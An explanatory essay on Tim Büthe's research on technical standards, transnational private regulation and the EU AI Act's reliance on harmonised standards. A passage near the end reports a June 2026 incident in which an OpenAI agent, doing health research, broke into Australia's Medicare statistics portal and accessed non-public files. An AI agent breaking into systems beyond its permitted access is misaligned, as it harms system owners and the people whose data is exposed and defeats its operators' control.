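# Tim Büthe on governing AI through standards and transnational regulation

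## Tim Büthe's career and what standards are

Tim Büthe is a political scientist who holds the chair of international relations at the Technical University of Munich. He studies how the rules of international markets come about and who benefits from them. Much of his work concerns technical standards, the written specifications that set things like the size of a bank card or the thread of a screw. In most industries, private organisations write them through committees of engineers that few outsiders have heard of. The European Union has asked organisations of this kind to work out technical details for its law on artificial intelligence (AI), which makes his research on trade and product standards relevant to the debate about governing AI.

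With Walter Mattli, a political scientist at Oxford, Büthe developed a theory of who wins when standard-setting moves to the international level. They set it out at length in their prize-winning book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), which is not about AI. In *Governing AI* (2022), Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues compared regulating a technology that learns on its own to herding cats. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, Büthe's former doctoral student and one of that essay's five authors, has published separately on how states cooperate and compete over AI standards.

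### From trade politics to AI

Büthe began studying in Frankfurt in 1990, then moved to Harvard, where he earned a bachelor's degree in government in 1995. He completed a doctorate in political science at Columbia University in 2002 and, after fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, joined Duke University in 2004. Duke gave him tenure in 2012. He took up his newly created chair in Munich on 1 July 2016, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Tim Büthe*. The Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities elected him a member in April 2024. Since January 2026 he has been a principal investigator of TransforM, a Munich research cluster on new technologies and social change, according to the Technical University of Munich's research portal.

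Besides standards for products, financial markets and medicine, Büthe studies the worldwide spread of competition law, foreign direct investment and private development aid, according to his Technical University of Munich profile. With Helen Milner of Princeton, he studied whether trade agreements bring more foreign investment to developing countries. An interest in institutions as sources of power connects these topics. In an interview for Akademie Aktuell's *Kurz vorgestellt* (2024), Büthe said he wants to understand how political, economic and legal institutions confer and limit power. He gave international technical standards as an example because they create winners and losers in global markets.

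He came to AI by way of standards for information technology. In 2019 the European Commission began funding TRIGGER ("Trends in Global Governance and Europe's Role"), a research consortium that Büthe led jointly with Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The whole grant was €2.49 million, according to a CV on the Technical University of Munich's website. About €133,000 of it went to Munich, for a project on governing information and communications technology through standards, and TRIGGER also supported von Ingersleben-Seip's doctoral research. According to the project's list of results in CORDIS's *TRends In Global Governance and Europe’s Role*, von Ingersleben-Seip and Büthe wrote the consortium's 2020 review of open standards and open-source software, while researchers from other institutions wrote the review of AI governance.

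In February 2020, Büthe, von Ingersleben-Seip and two colleagues held a three-day workshop near Munich on governing new technologies. Büthe and his four co-authors on the 2022 essay edited the November 2022 special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* on the governance of AI, which the essay introduces. In the essay, they thank the workshop's participants and say that some of the ideas in the closing section came from discussions within TRIGGER. The funding they acknowledge came from their own university.

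In more practical work on AI, Büthe and Johannes Fottner, a Munich professor of logistics, led a project to build software that assigns shifts and tasks according to employees' preferences. Most such software optimises for efficiency or profit, and the Technical University of Munich's *Human Preference-Aware Optimization System (HPAO)* presents the project as an alternative that could leave workers more autonomy. The project contributed to several papers in 2021 and 2022, including one on human autonomy under algorithmic management.

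Still, Büthe has published little on AI. The Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften's *Wissenschaftliche Veröffentlichungen*, which covers his publications up to 2024, lists the special issue, its introduction and two papers on allocating workers by algorithm among dozens of items on other subjects. The latest publications on the university's research portal, from 2023 to 2025, deal with COVID-19, research methods and development banks' electricity investments. His chair still names the governance of AI and digital platforms among its research themes, and he mentioned AI governance in passing in the 2024 interview. But the main sources for his views on AI are one co-authored essay and a theory he developed for other products.

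### What a standard is

In February 1904 a fire destroyed much of the historic centre of Baltimore. Fire companies came to help from nearby towns and from Washington, Philadelphia and even New York, but most could do little because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants or one another. *Standards for global markets*, a 2010 handbook chapter by Büthe and Mattli, uses the episode to show what standards are for, though it misdates the fire to 1906. None of the equipment was defective. Baltimore's own crews could connect their hoses, at least within a given neighbourhood, so their local standards worked well enough until outside help arrived. Engineers in different cities had separately solved the same simple problem in different ways.

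Büthe and Mattli define a standard as a prescription for how people should behave or what characteristics things should have, often in technical terms. They count standards as instruments of governance alongside social norms and government regulations, but distinguish them from both. Standards are more explicit than most social norms. People learn to queue without reading a rule, for example, while a standard for hose couplings has to give the diameter and the thread. Regulations can be just as explicit, but they are legally binding, and standards are not unless a legislature or an agency makes them the technical basis of a law or regulation. Büthe and Mattli say this happens often and with growing frequency. A contract can also make a standard binding on the parties who sign it.

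Calling standards "voluntary" can therefore be misleading. For example, a standard for gas stoves might specify a design that will not leak when the oven heats up and its parts expand. Even if no law requires compliance, a careful customer may ask whether the stove complies, a firm that buys parts in bulk may refuse any that do not, and a government agency may make compliance a condition of its order. A manufacturer who ignores the standard may therefore lose sales. Political scientists use the term private regulation when non-governmental bodies make rules that firms in practice have to follow, and product standards are among the clearest examples.

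Standards are also useful. They let a bank card work in another bank's machine and a mechanic replace a worn bolt without measuring it. Manufacturers can make one product for many customers, and engineers can build on existing solutions. Büthe and Mattli give the freight container as an example. Once its dimensions were standard, dockers could move it from ship to train to lorry without unpacking it, and the cost of long-distance shipping fell sharply.

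### Four ways to get one

Büthe and Mattli distinguish four routes by which a product standard comes about. They are ideal types, and real standards can mix them.

On the first route, a public agency with sole authority over an issue works out a specification internally, hears outside parties under set rules, and then imposes the result on industry or on its own suppliers. For example, a country's road-safety agency prescribes a crash-test dummy's height, weight and sensor positions, and carmakers must test with that dummy to get approval.

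In the second route, several public agencies each write their own specification, and one may prevail because its agency controls access to the market that producers most want to enter. For decades, for example, both the US federal government and the state of California set exhaust limits for new cars. A manufacturer that wanted to build one version for the whole country had a reason to meet California's stricter limits, though no authority required it to do so nationwide. California's specification became what economists call a *de facto* standard, one that prevails through use.

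Private firms can also set standards by competing in the market. They develop rival specifications, alone or in small groups, and buyers decide which one becomes the standard. Microsoft Windows became a standard for personal computers this way, as did Blu-ray for high-definition discs. Buyers who chose the losing format were left with obsolete equipment.

The fourth route is the committee, where firms and other interested parties cooperate voluntarily in a standards body, a private organisation that the industry recognises as the proper place to set standards. This kind of work produced the standard bank card, with its fixed length, width and thickness and its magnetic strip always in the same place. Anyone with a stake in the matter can in principle take part, but manufacturers and their industrial customers dominate, while consumer groups, labour representatives and other non-commercial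 interests have little representation. Büthe and Mattli consider this the most important route for most industries in most countries, and their theory is about how it works when the committee is international.

### ISO, IEC and how a committee decides

Büthe and Mattli estimated in 2010 that two bodies account for about 80 per cent of all international product standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, covers almost everything else. Both are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and in most rich countries these are also private. Rules of this kind are transnational because they cross borders through firms, experts and associations, without a treaty between governments.

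The secretariats in Geneva are small, and specialised committees and working groups draft the standards. At the end of 2009, ISO had more than 200 technical committees, over 2,400 working groups and roughly 50,000 participants. Most participants come from industry, and their employers pay for their time and travel. National bodies often run a "mirror committee", in which domestic experts agree on what their delegates should say abroad.

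A standard passes through five formal stages: proposal, preparation, committee work, enquiry and approval. Participants settle its scope and basic principles in the early stages and its details in the later ones. Once a stage is over, they cannot reopen what they settled there unless the members reject the draft outright at a later stage. A firm that first hears of a project when the full draft circulates for comment can still argue about details, but it has missed the discussion of what the standard should cover.

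Throughout, the committees aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition, a much weaker requirement than unanimity. The opposition has to rest on technical reasons. If a delegation shows that a proposed connector overheats, the others have to address the problem, but the committee may overrule a delegation that objects only because its manufacturers would have to buy new machines, and committees have done so. The rule makes it hard for a government to block a standard on purely political grounds. It also favors those who can turn a commercial interest into an engineering argument, which takes expertise and money. At the end, the national members vote on the draft. Each country has one vote, whatever its size, and adoption requires more than a simple majority.

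### How voluntary standards gained legal weight

Until the 1980s, ISO and IEC were little known outside engineering. Most new product standards were national, and differences between countries mattered little as long as tariffs were high. As tariffs fell, these differences became noticeable obstacles to trade. Some were accidents of history, such as the use of letter paper in America and A4 almost everywhere else, but others were deliberate. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. One estimate from the late 1990s was that divergent standards cost the United States alone $20 billion to $40 billion in sales.

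Many national standards protect health and safety, so governments chose to harmonise standards rather than abolish them. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member governments to use international standards wherever possible as the basis for laws and regulations that affect access to their markets. An ISO standard remains voluntary for firms until a country writes it into law. But a government that wants to regulate gas stoves now has to start from the international standard, if a suitable one exists, and a foreign manufacturer must then build to that standard or give up the market, even if it never sent anyone to the committee. Büthe and Mattli credit the agreement with speeding up the move of standard-setting from national bodies to ISO and IEC. They report that by 2010 the overwhelming majority of new product standards were in substance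 international.

Domestic law can give standards a similar role in AI. The European Union's AI Act, which Csernatoni (2025) describes in *The EU's AI Power Play* as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI systems in use, ties the duties of developers and users to the risk a system poses. It has taken effect in stages since 2024, with the chapter that covers large language models following in summer 2025, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. Kalvaityte explains in *The changing role of the European Commission in standard-setting* that companies can show they meet the Act's requirements by following standards, and the European Commission has delegated the writing of those standards.

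## Why the 2022 essay compares governing AI to herding cats

The cats in the essay's title are the AI systems. Büthe and colleagues write that to govern AI is to try to regulate something with "a (more or less prominent) mind of its own". Because "herding cats" usually means coordinating a group of headstrong colleagues, a reader could easily take the cats to be the regulators, who are also numerous. By 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted 1,459 AI-related policy measures among its members alone.

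The 2022 essay bases the comparison partly on the democratic ideal that everyone whom AI affects should have a chance to shape how it develops, and perhaps also those who would miss out on its benefits if it never arrived. It adds that regulators struggle with any technology that changes quickly, and argues that AI poses a difficulty beyond speed. Developers build AI to learn and adapt on its own, increasingly faster than people can, whereas a mobile phone changes because engineers change it.

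The democratic ideal is hard to meet even apart from the problems that the cat comparison describes. In 2011 Büthe and Mattli hoped that modest public funding might be enough to sustain public participation in technical rule-making. The 2022 essay is more cautious, citing newer research that found participation much harder to sustain on complex, fast-changing issues. Timing is another problem. Ideally, rules and applications would develop together, because many risks appear only once people start using a technology. But early choices tend to become entrenched, and in *Algorithms, data, and platforms*, an article in the same special issue, Nitzberg and Zysman (2022) considered the time for setting rules too short for such a gradual approach.

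### How far AI systems learn on their own

The comparison depends mostly on the claim about learning, which is easy to overstate. Most machine-learning systems learn before anyone uses them. Zysman and Nitzberg described the process in an earlier paper, also called *Governing AI* (2020). Developers give a system a large set of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts millions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the outputs fit. In operation, the system calculates the most likely or best output based on that training. A tumour detector built this way does not improve with use in a hospital unless someone collects new scans and trains it again.

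Some systems already came closer to the essay's description of AI in 2022, such as recommendation software that operators keep updating with data on what users click. Büthe and colleagues also qualify this description, calling autonomous learning a defining but "still quite limited" characteristic of AI.

Today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing the web or running code) mostly follow the older pattern too. Developers generally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can draw on the conversation, saved notes or a web search, but this is more like consulting a file than retraining. Large changes in ability usually come with the release of a new version.

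This lets regulators test a particular version, but it does not make the system predictable. Büthe and colleagues note that many algorithms search for solutions in ways that do not guarantee the same result twice. A small change in the data can also change the answer, and an agent with fixed parameters can still act in ways nobody expected. The comparison with cats therefore fits AI systems' behavior better than their learning.

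### A definition and three features

Büthe and colleagues define AI as systems that gather inputs from their environment, process them and use algorithms to relate them to stored data. Such systems can carry out a wide variety of tasks without constant human intervention. Because they can learn, they can support, imitate or even improve on human decisions, though "only with regard to well-specified, albeit possibly quite complex tasks".

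German works council representatives, who speak for employees inside firms, told Büthe in August and September 2022 that employer associations were trying to narrow the definition of AI in the draft AI Act. If only the machine-learning components counted as AI, employers would not have to disclose how the rest of the software worked, and employees would have no say over it.

The essay draws on Nitzberg and Zysman for three features that set AI apart. One is its dependence on large amounts of data. Detailed medical histories could help researchers find treatments for rare diseases, but a lender that lets its software use applicants' sex, age or neighbourhood may perpetuate existing inequities. Rules therefore have to settle who may use data and which data should not be used.

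Another reason for the comparison is that AI learns semi-autonomously. It is good at finding solutions that are at least locally optimal, but it cannot decide what to optimise. Software could try to infer people's priorities from their behaviour, and might do so better than most people could. But Büthe and colleagues argue that leaving the choice of goals to a machine already involves a more fundamental moral decision, which people should make themselves.

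The last feature is that firms combine AI with many other systems, from robotic exoskeletons to content moderation. Chatbots and exoskeletons need different precautions against errors, so general principles are not enough on their own. Nitzberg and Zysman recommend combining sector-specific rules with principles that apply across all sectors.

They also warn against regulating AI in isolation. In 2020 they compared this to writing rules for steam engines when the first factories appeared. In their view, the factories of the digital economy are the large platform firms, which collect the data that AI needs. Unless governments regulate them, these firms set de facto rules for data and algorithms without having to bargain with anyone.

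The limit to "well-specified" tasks is now outdated. The essay appeared online on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe general-purpose models as able to generate text, images and predictions and to make decisions on someone's behalf. The user specifies the task, often vaguely, after the developer has finished the model.

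Büthe and colleagues also followed Nitzberg and Zysman in thinking it was too early to worry about governing artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human intelligence in all areas. In their 2020 paper, Nitzberg and Zysman advised policymakers to concentrate on narrow AI, because existing systems were less sensitive to context than a toddler or a house pet. They did not rule out that general AI would come. But by 2025 the European Union was working out rules for general-purpose models, and one draft of its code of practice listed loss of oversight among the main risks.

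### What it means to explain AI

Requiring that people can understand AI systems is one obvious remedy if those systems are hard to predict. Büthe and colleagues find that writers on "explainable AI" mean at least three different things by the term.

In the modest sense, someone can explain how an algorithm works, perhaps even to a layperson, or reconstruct afterwards how it arrived at a result. Such reconstructions are expensive, so people rarely do them. The essay compares them to stress-testing a small sample in quality control.

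A more demanding version is that people should understand an algorithm well enough to predict its decisions. Büthe and colleagues call this misleading because the same algorithm may not give the same result twice.

The strongest version of human oversight requires a person to follow every step as the system works and to use what they saw to approve or reject its recommendation. Büthe and his coauthors object to this on practical grounds. AI is useful largely because it processes more data than people can, and does it faster. A bank that made its fraud-detection software wait while an employee checked each step would lose most of the benefit.

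Büthe and colleagues do not think that legitimate AI needs this much. Few people understand how their water supply or postal service works. They leave the details to experts and have some way to hold them to account when things go wrong. Büthe and colleagues suggest that people may one day see AI the same way, but they call for research on when such delegation is acceptable and when it works well.

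The comparison depends heavily on the accountability mechanism. Residents notice when brown water comes out of the tap, and a laboratory can test it against agreed limits, but someone whose loan application fails because of biased software may never learn that bias was the reason. The modest kind of explanation would matter a great deal in that case, because without it people might not notice they had grounds to complain.

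### Which algorithms people would prohibit

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, studied whether citizens accept such delegation. He used a conjoint experiment, a survey method in which people choose between alternatives whose characteristics vary at random. In 2019 he recruited 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, showed each of them five pairs of hypothetical algorithms, and asked which one in each pair the authorities should prohibit.

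The algorithms differed in seven characteristics: the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, the number of new jobs elsewhere, privacy, transparency, discrimination, the field of use, and whether the algorithm made choices between humans and things. These varied independently, so Ehret could estimate how much each changed the probability of a prohibition. The table gives some of his results in percentage points, with parentheses around those that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

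| Country | High risk of job loss | New jobs created | Data gathered without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | (−3) | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | (+9) | (+4) |
| India | +7 | (−7) | +8 | (+2) |

The Indian figure for job loss refers to a "somewhat high" risk. Views on jobs were fairly similar across countries, while views on privacy and discrimination varied more. In Germany and the United Kingdom, ethical concerns outweighed economic ones. German respondents were even less likely than average to prohibit an algorithm that put many people out of work and created no new jobs, if it respected privacy, did not discriminate and was easy to understand.

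Respondents also resisted opaque algorithms, particularly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Chile. But Ehret found that only the British clearly preferred algorithms that anyone could understand to those that only experts could understand. In the other four countries, there was no significant difference. This fits the comparison with water supply, since most respondents seemed content if only experts understood the algorithms.

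The samples are a weak basis for conclusions about whole countries. Ehret had fewer than 200 respondents per country on average, all from opt-in online panels, and the Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated and male. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so their choices show which features they disliked most but not how many of them wanted any prohibition. The method is better suited to comparing the importance of jobs and privacy within a sample than to ranking countries.

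### From principles to rules

Companies, governments and research institutions have published many ethics guidelines for AI. Büthe and colleagues cite a finding that these guidelines largely agree on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Yet most large developers had made only vague commitments by 2022. Start-ups were even less likely to adopt such principles. The essay attributes this to their focus on short-term survival rather than to weaker morals.

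Büthe and colleagues want ethics and governance to develop together. Ethical principles can guide developers where legislators cannot yet foresee the effects of an application, and legislators can turn those principles into concrete rules once the application is established. A manufacturer of driverless cars, for example, cannot learn from an abstract commitment to safety when a person may override the software or what counts as a "safe condition". Manufacturers often welcome binding rules on such points because they then know what the law permits.

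The essay distinguishes "hard" rules (laws and regulations) for critical applications from "soft" rules, such as codes of ethics, for the rest. Other articles in the special issue examine who might write these rules. Auld and colleagues look at private ethics standards, and Djeffal and colleagues look at national AI strategies.

### When people rely too much on AI

A popular safeguard is to let AI advise and a person decide. Büthe and colleagues cite research showing that most people view AI much more favourably under this arrangement. But the person may come to rely on the advice too much. The essay explains this risk using what the political scientist Robert Jervis called system effects, indirect consequences that arise when people change their behaviour in response to a new safeguard or tool.

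His example concerns oil tankers. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the US government required new tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls, so that a puncture in the outer hull would not necessarily cause a leak. In Jervis's account, shipping companies or their captains used the extra protection to sail faster and take more risks, which cancelled most of the environmental benefit the government had hoped for.

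Büthe and colleagues expect something similar from AI advice. The software answers almost instantly, draws on more data than anyone could read and often presents a single recommendation as if it were certain. A doctor or a loan officer may assume that the recommendation reflects everything relevant. They may then think a mistake is less likely and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Human review would then provide less protection than it appears to.

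The mechanism is plausible, but the essay supports it with an analogy and earlier research and does not measure how AI users behave. Unlike a captain, who knows that he is sailing faster, someone who relies on software may not notice that they have stopped checking it, which would make the effect harder to correct.

### Governing uses instead of the technology

Most of the special issue treats AI as a technology to govern. At the end of the essay, Büthe and colleagues suggest that it might be better to govern how people and organisations use AI, and to punish abuse. A regulator that did this would not have to predict where the technology will go next, which would avoid much of the difficulty that the essay compares to herding cats.

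The essay's main example is health data. Insurers and employers could use AI to estimate a person's risk of illness and then refuse them a policy or a job. Many countries guard against this by restricting who may collect, combine and analyse medical data. But the same restrictions slow research on rare diseases and make epidemics harder to detect early. Büthe and colleagues think it might be much better to loosen the restrictions, ban insurers from denying coverage on health grounds and employers from discriminating, and enforce the bans vigorously. Public subsidies could help insure people at high risk.

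This assumes that the harm lies in what others do with the data. Ehret's German respondents seem to have felt differently, since gathering data without consent increased their support for prohibiting an algorithm more than the risk of unemployment did. A patient may also object to a stranger reading her medical file even if she keeps her job and her insurance. So the proposal would probably need rules on consent as well as the prohibitions.

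European lawmakers have since adopted a rule that partly follows this approach. A ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It does not prohibit image generators as such. According to the legal text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), people and organisations that use an AI system break the law only if they use it to make such material.

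The rule for providers goes further. They are liable if their system is intended for this purpose, or if its design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not installed adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Safeguards might include safe prompt design or software that detects abuse, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Even for a clear case of abuse, then, legislators regulated the technology as well as its use.

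The proposal deals less well with harm that no user intends. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Health research is the kind of use the proposal is meant to encourage, and a law that punishes people who use AI to break into computers would not obviously apply to someone who had asked for research.

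Zysman and Nitzberg described this type of problem in 2020. They considered the unintended effects of systems used by well-meaning people as important as malicious use. Their example of such effects was YouTube, whose recommendation software had the narrow objective of keeping people watching. According to an academic they cite, it did this partly by offering ever more extreme versions of similar videos.

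The AI Act does regulate the technology itself when it comes to general-purpose models. Its risk categories depend largely on what a system is for, and Torchio and Goodger explain that general-purpose models fall outside them. Instead, the Act places duties on the companies that provide the models, whatever their customers later do with them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. All providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk", which regulators can judge partly by the computing power used in training, have further safety and security duties, including outside evaluations of most new models.

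The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's notice. An evaluation before release may reveal that an agent will break into a closed system. Torchio and Goodger still see a gap, because companies don't have to hand over their full reports until they release a model, and by then it may be too late to deal with a dangerous ability.

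Büthe and colleagues could reply that companies use AI too. OpenAI gave an agent access to the internet, and a law on uses could hold the company responsible for the result regardless of what anyone intended. The essay is compatible with this reply because it refers to uses by organisations as well as by individuals. But if releasing a model counts as a use, a rule about safe release is hard to distinguish from a rule about the technology. Büthe and colleagues also present their proposal tentatively, as a subject for future research.

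Another option is to keep regulating the technology but make the rules easier to adapt. Hong, Lee and colleagues, also in the special issue, studied how the United Kingdom and South Korea regulate driverless cars. They define regulation as flexible if it lets firms choose how to meet its objectives. For example, a flexible rule could require a car to stop safely when a sensor fails and let the manufacturer decide how. The rule can then stay the same if the software changes.

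To compare countries, Hong and colleagues built an index that covers the structure of the rules, their enforcement and how regulators take in feedback. British regulation scored as more flexible than South Korean regulation. A high score means that manufacturers have more choices, but not necessarily that roads are safer. Someone still has to judge whether a chosen solution meets the objective. Under the AI Act, much of that judgement will depend on standards from two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

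## Who gains when private bodies write the standards

Most technical problems have more than one workable solution. When a committee makes one of them the standard, firms that already use it can carry on, while the others have to redesign products or replace machines. Firms may therefore disagree about which solution to adopt, but all of them may still prefer a common standard to none, because it opens more markets to them. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) used the concept to explain why some countries' firms do better than others when standard-setting becomes international. They later developed the explanation in *The New Global Rulers*.

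### What the first mover gains

Suppose a European and an American firm both make hospital pumps. The European pump has a round plug and the American one a flat plug. A common plug would be worth €10 million to each firm because it could sell to the other's customers. Changing plugs would cost a firm €6 million. The table shows what each firm gains in millions of euros, with the European firm first. The figures are invented.

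| | American firm uses round plug | American firm uses flat plug |
|---|---|---|
| **European firm uses round plug** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **European firm uses flat plug** | −6, −6 | 4, 10 |

If each firm keeps its own plug, neither gains anything. If both use the round plug, the European firm gains €10 million and the American firm €4 million, after paying for the change. Neither would then want to switch alone. If both use the flat plug, the gains are reversed, and again neither would want to switch alone. Game theorists call these two outcomes Nash equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the firms will reach.

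Timing can decide which plug becomes the standard. If the European firm hears of the project first, it can get the round plug into the draft before its competitor arrives. The American firm can then accept the round plug and gain €4 million, or refuse and gain nothing, so it accepts. Moving first is worth €6 million to the European firm, the difference between getting its own plug and having to switch. The American firm may resent the result, although it is better off than it would be without a standard.

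The second firm would refuse if switching cost more than the common standard was worth. Switching costs are high for household plugs, for example. Büthe and Mattli note that a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries, and plugs still differ even between countries with the same voltage. Real committees have many more than two participants, and Mattli and Büthe call their own two-player models too simple to describe them.

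### Early news and a single voice

Firms can move first in ISO or IEC only if they hear of a project before the committee settles its scope. It also helps if a country's firms agree, because committees try to accommodate each national member's technical objections. If two American manufacturers want different voltages, the committee has no single American position to accommodate.

Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's own standards system largely determines whether its firms have these advantages. They call the fit between the national system and the international body "institutional complementarity." A European country usually has one national standards body, with a hierarchy much like ISO's. Because it exists to produce a single national standard, it has channels for passing news to firms and procedures for combining their views. When a project moves to ISO, the same procedures produce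 a national position. European countries can also agree on a common position beforehand in the regional standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

The United States has several hundred standards organisations, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with one another, and many depend on selling their standards. An organisation that learns of a new ISO project therefore has a reason to tell only its members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country in ISO, but the American system has no way to make these organisations agree on a position.

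Mattli and Büthe call the role of these differences "largely accidental", because countries developed their systems for domestic reasons. They do not consider the European system better in general, and they found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European standards. But American firms cannot ignore ISO, because developing countries, including India and Brazil, increasingly base their regulations on international standards.

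In accounting, the advantage is reversed, and American interests tend to prevail. The International Accounting Standards Board, also a private body, writes the rules for company accounts in more than a hundred countries. Büthe and Mattli explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that early information and a single voice matter there too, but that American institutions provide them in finance and European ones do not. The United States has one main private body for company accounting rules, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, while Europe had no comparable single voice. The reversal is strong evidence for the theory, because neither American economic power nor a general European skill at committee work would explain both results.

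### What firms reported

Büthe and Mattli tested the product side of the theory with a business survey in 2001 and 2002. They questioned standards managers and technical experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About a third of those contacted replied, giving 1,385 responses.

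Most respondents expected standards to be developed increasingly at the international level (87 per cent in US firms and 95 per cent in European firms; N = 1,195). But only 52 per cent of American respondents said that standards *should* be developed first and foremost at that level, compared with 93 per cent of European respondents (N = 1,116).

Two older theories have trouble explaining this split. Realists, who explain international outcomes by the power of states, would expect American and European firms to do about equally well, because both sides have similar economic and political resources. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli described standard-setting as a search by engineers for the best technical solution, which should give no region systematic reasons to complain. Büthe and Mattli then looked for other differences that their own theory would predict.

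| Survey result | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals differ from the firm's practice often or very often | 21% | 9% |
| Firm usually hears of a new standard in the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Firm knows of it by the public enquiry stage | under 70% | 83% |
| Early involvement is important or very important for influence | 73% | 79% |
| Firm often asks its national standards body for help | 3% | 16% |

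European firms also took part more often. Among firms with similar exports, switching costs, committee experience and other characteristics, Büthe and Mattli found that a European firm was 11.5 percentage points less likely than an American one to take part rarely or never. A firm's size made no difference once they had allowed for these factors.

Firms seldom asked their governments for help. About 9 per cent of American firms asked the Department of Commerce sometimes or often, compared with 14 per cent of European firms that asked a ministry or agency. If government power decided the outcome, American firms should have asked more often, because their standards system is weaker.

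A simpler explanation for Europe's success is that European countries together have dozens of votes in ISO, while the United States has one. This could explain some of the resentment among American firms, but not why they hear of proposals later. The survey also relies on firms' own accounts of themselves, and none of the five industries was software.

### Whether governments matter more

Bjørkholt (2025) makes a more serious criticism, disputing Büthe and Mattli's claim that states play little role in private standard-setting. In her University of Oslo doctoral thesis, *The Politics of International Standardization*, she argues that relations between states affect negotiations at ISO even though states are not members. She studied ISO's work from 2004 to 2021 and measured how many pages of a standard each committee produced per day of negotiation, treating slow progress as a sign of conflict.

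Committees worked more slowly when their members imposed high tariffs on one another, and faster when more of them belonged to the same defensive alliances. Her other seven measures of economic and political distance were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. She also compared the wording of countries' patents with that of ISO standards published the following year. The two were slightly more alike for general-purpose technologies such as electronics and information technology, which she takes as evidence that countries promote standards that suit their own industries. But patents and standards in these fields may simply share more vocabulary.

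Bjørkholt did not test institutional complementarity directly, because she had too little data on how national standards bodies differ. Her results on speed do not show whose specification won. Firms from countries in a trade dispute might also argue longer without any instruction from their governments. Still, her findings make it harder to treat ISO committees as separate from politics between states.

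### Applying the theory to AI

*The New Global Rulers* is about manufactured goods and accounting, so applying it to AI goes beyond Büthe and Mattli's evidence. But two of the same institutions, ISO and IEC, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which has 51 participating national members. It had published or begun 82 standards by November 2025, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026). If institutional complementarity works there as it does for steel or medical devices, European firms should hear of proposals earlier than American ones and present more unified positions.

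The theory predicts this, but the 2001–02 survey cannot confirm it. Bjørkholt leaves open whether state-centred or market-based national systems do better in fast-moving digital technologies.

Europe's advantage may also be smaller in AI. Büthe and Mattli accounted for American firms' European subsidiaries in their analysis because American firms that have them behave more like European firms, and the largest American AI companies have offices across Europe. Some of these companies may not need a standards committee at all if, as Nitzberg and Zysman argue, the practices of large platforms become standards through use. A small American developer with no foreign offices fits the theory better. Company size may therefore matter more in AI than it did in the survey, but that too is an inference, and none of these studies measured it.

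### How harmonised standards work

Standards matter more in the European Union because they can help firms show that they comply with the law. Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards, which recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems. For example, the law may require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to deal with bias in its data, while a standard sets out how to measure the bias and what to do about it.

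The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in 2021, writes the drafts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the committee has over 1,000 experts in five working groups. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

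Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and its own request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Firms can prove compliance in other ways, but this is usually more complicated and expensive.

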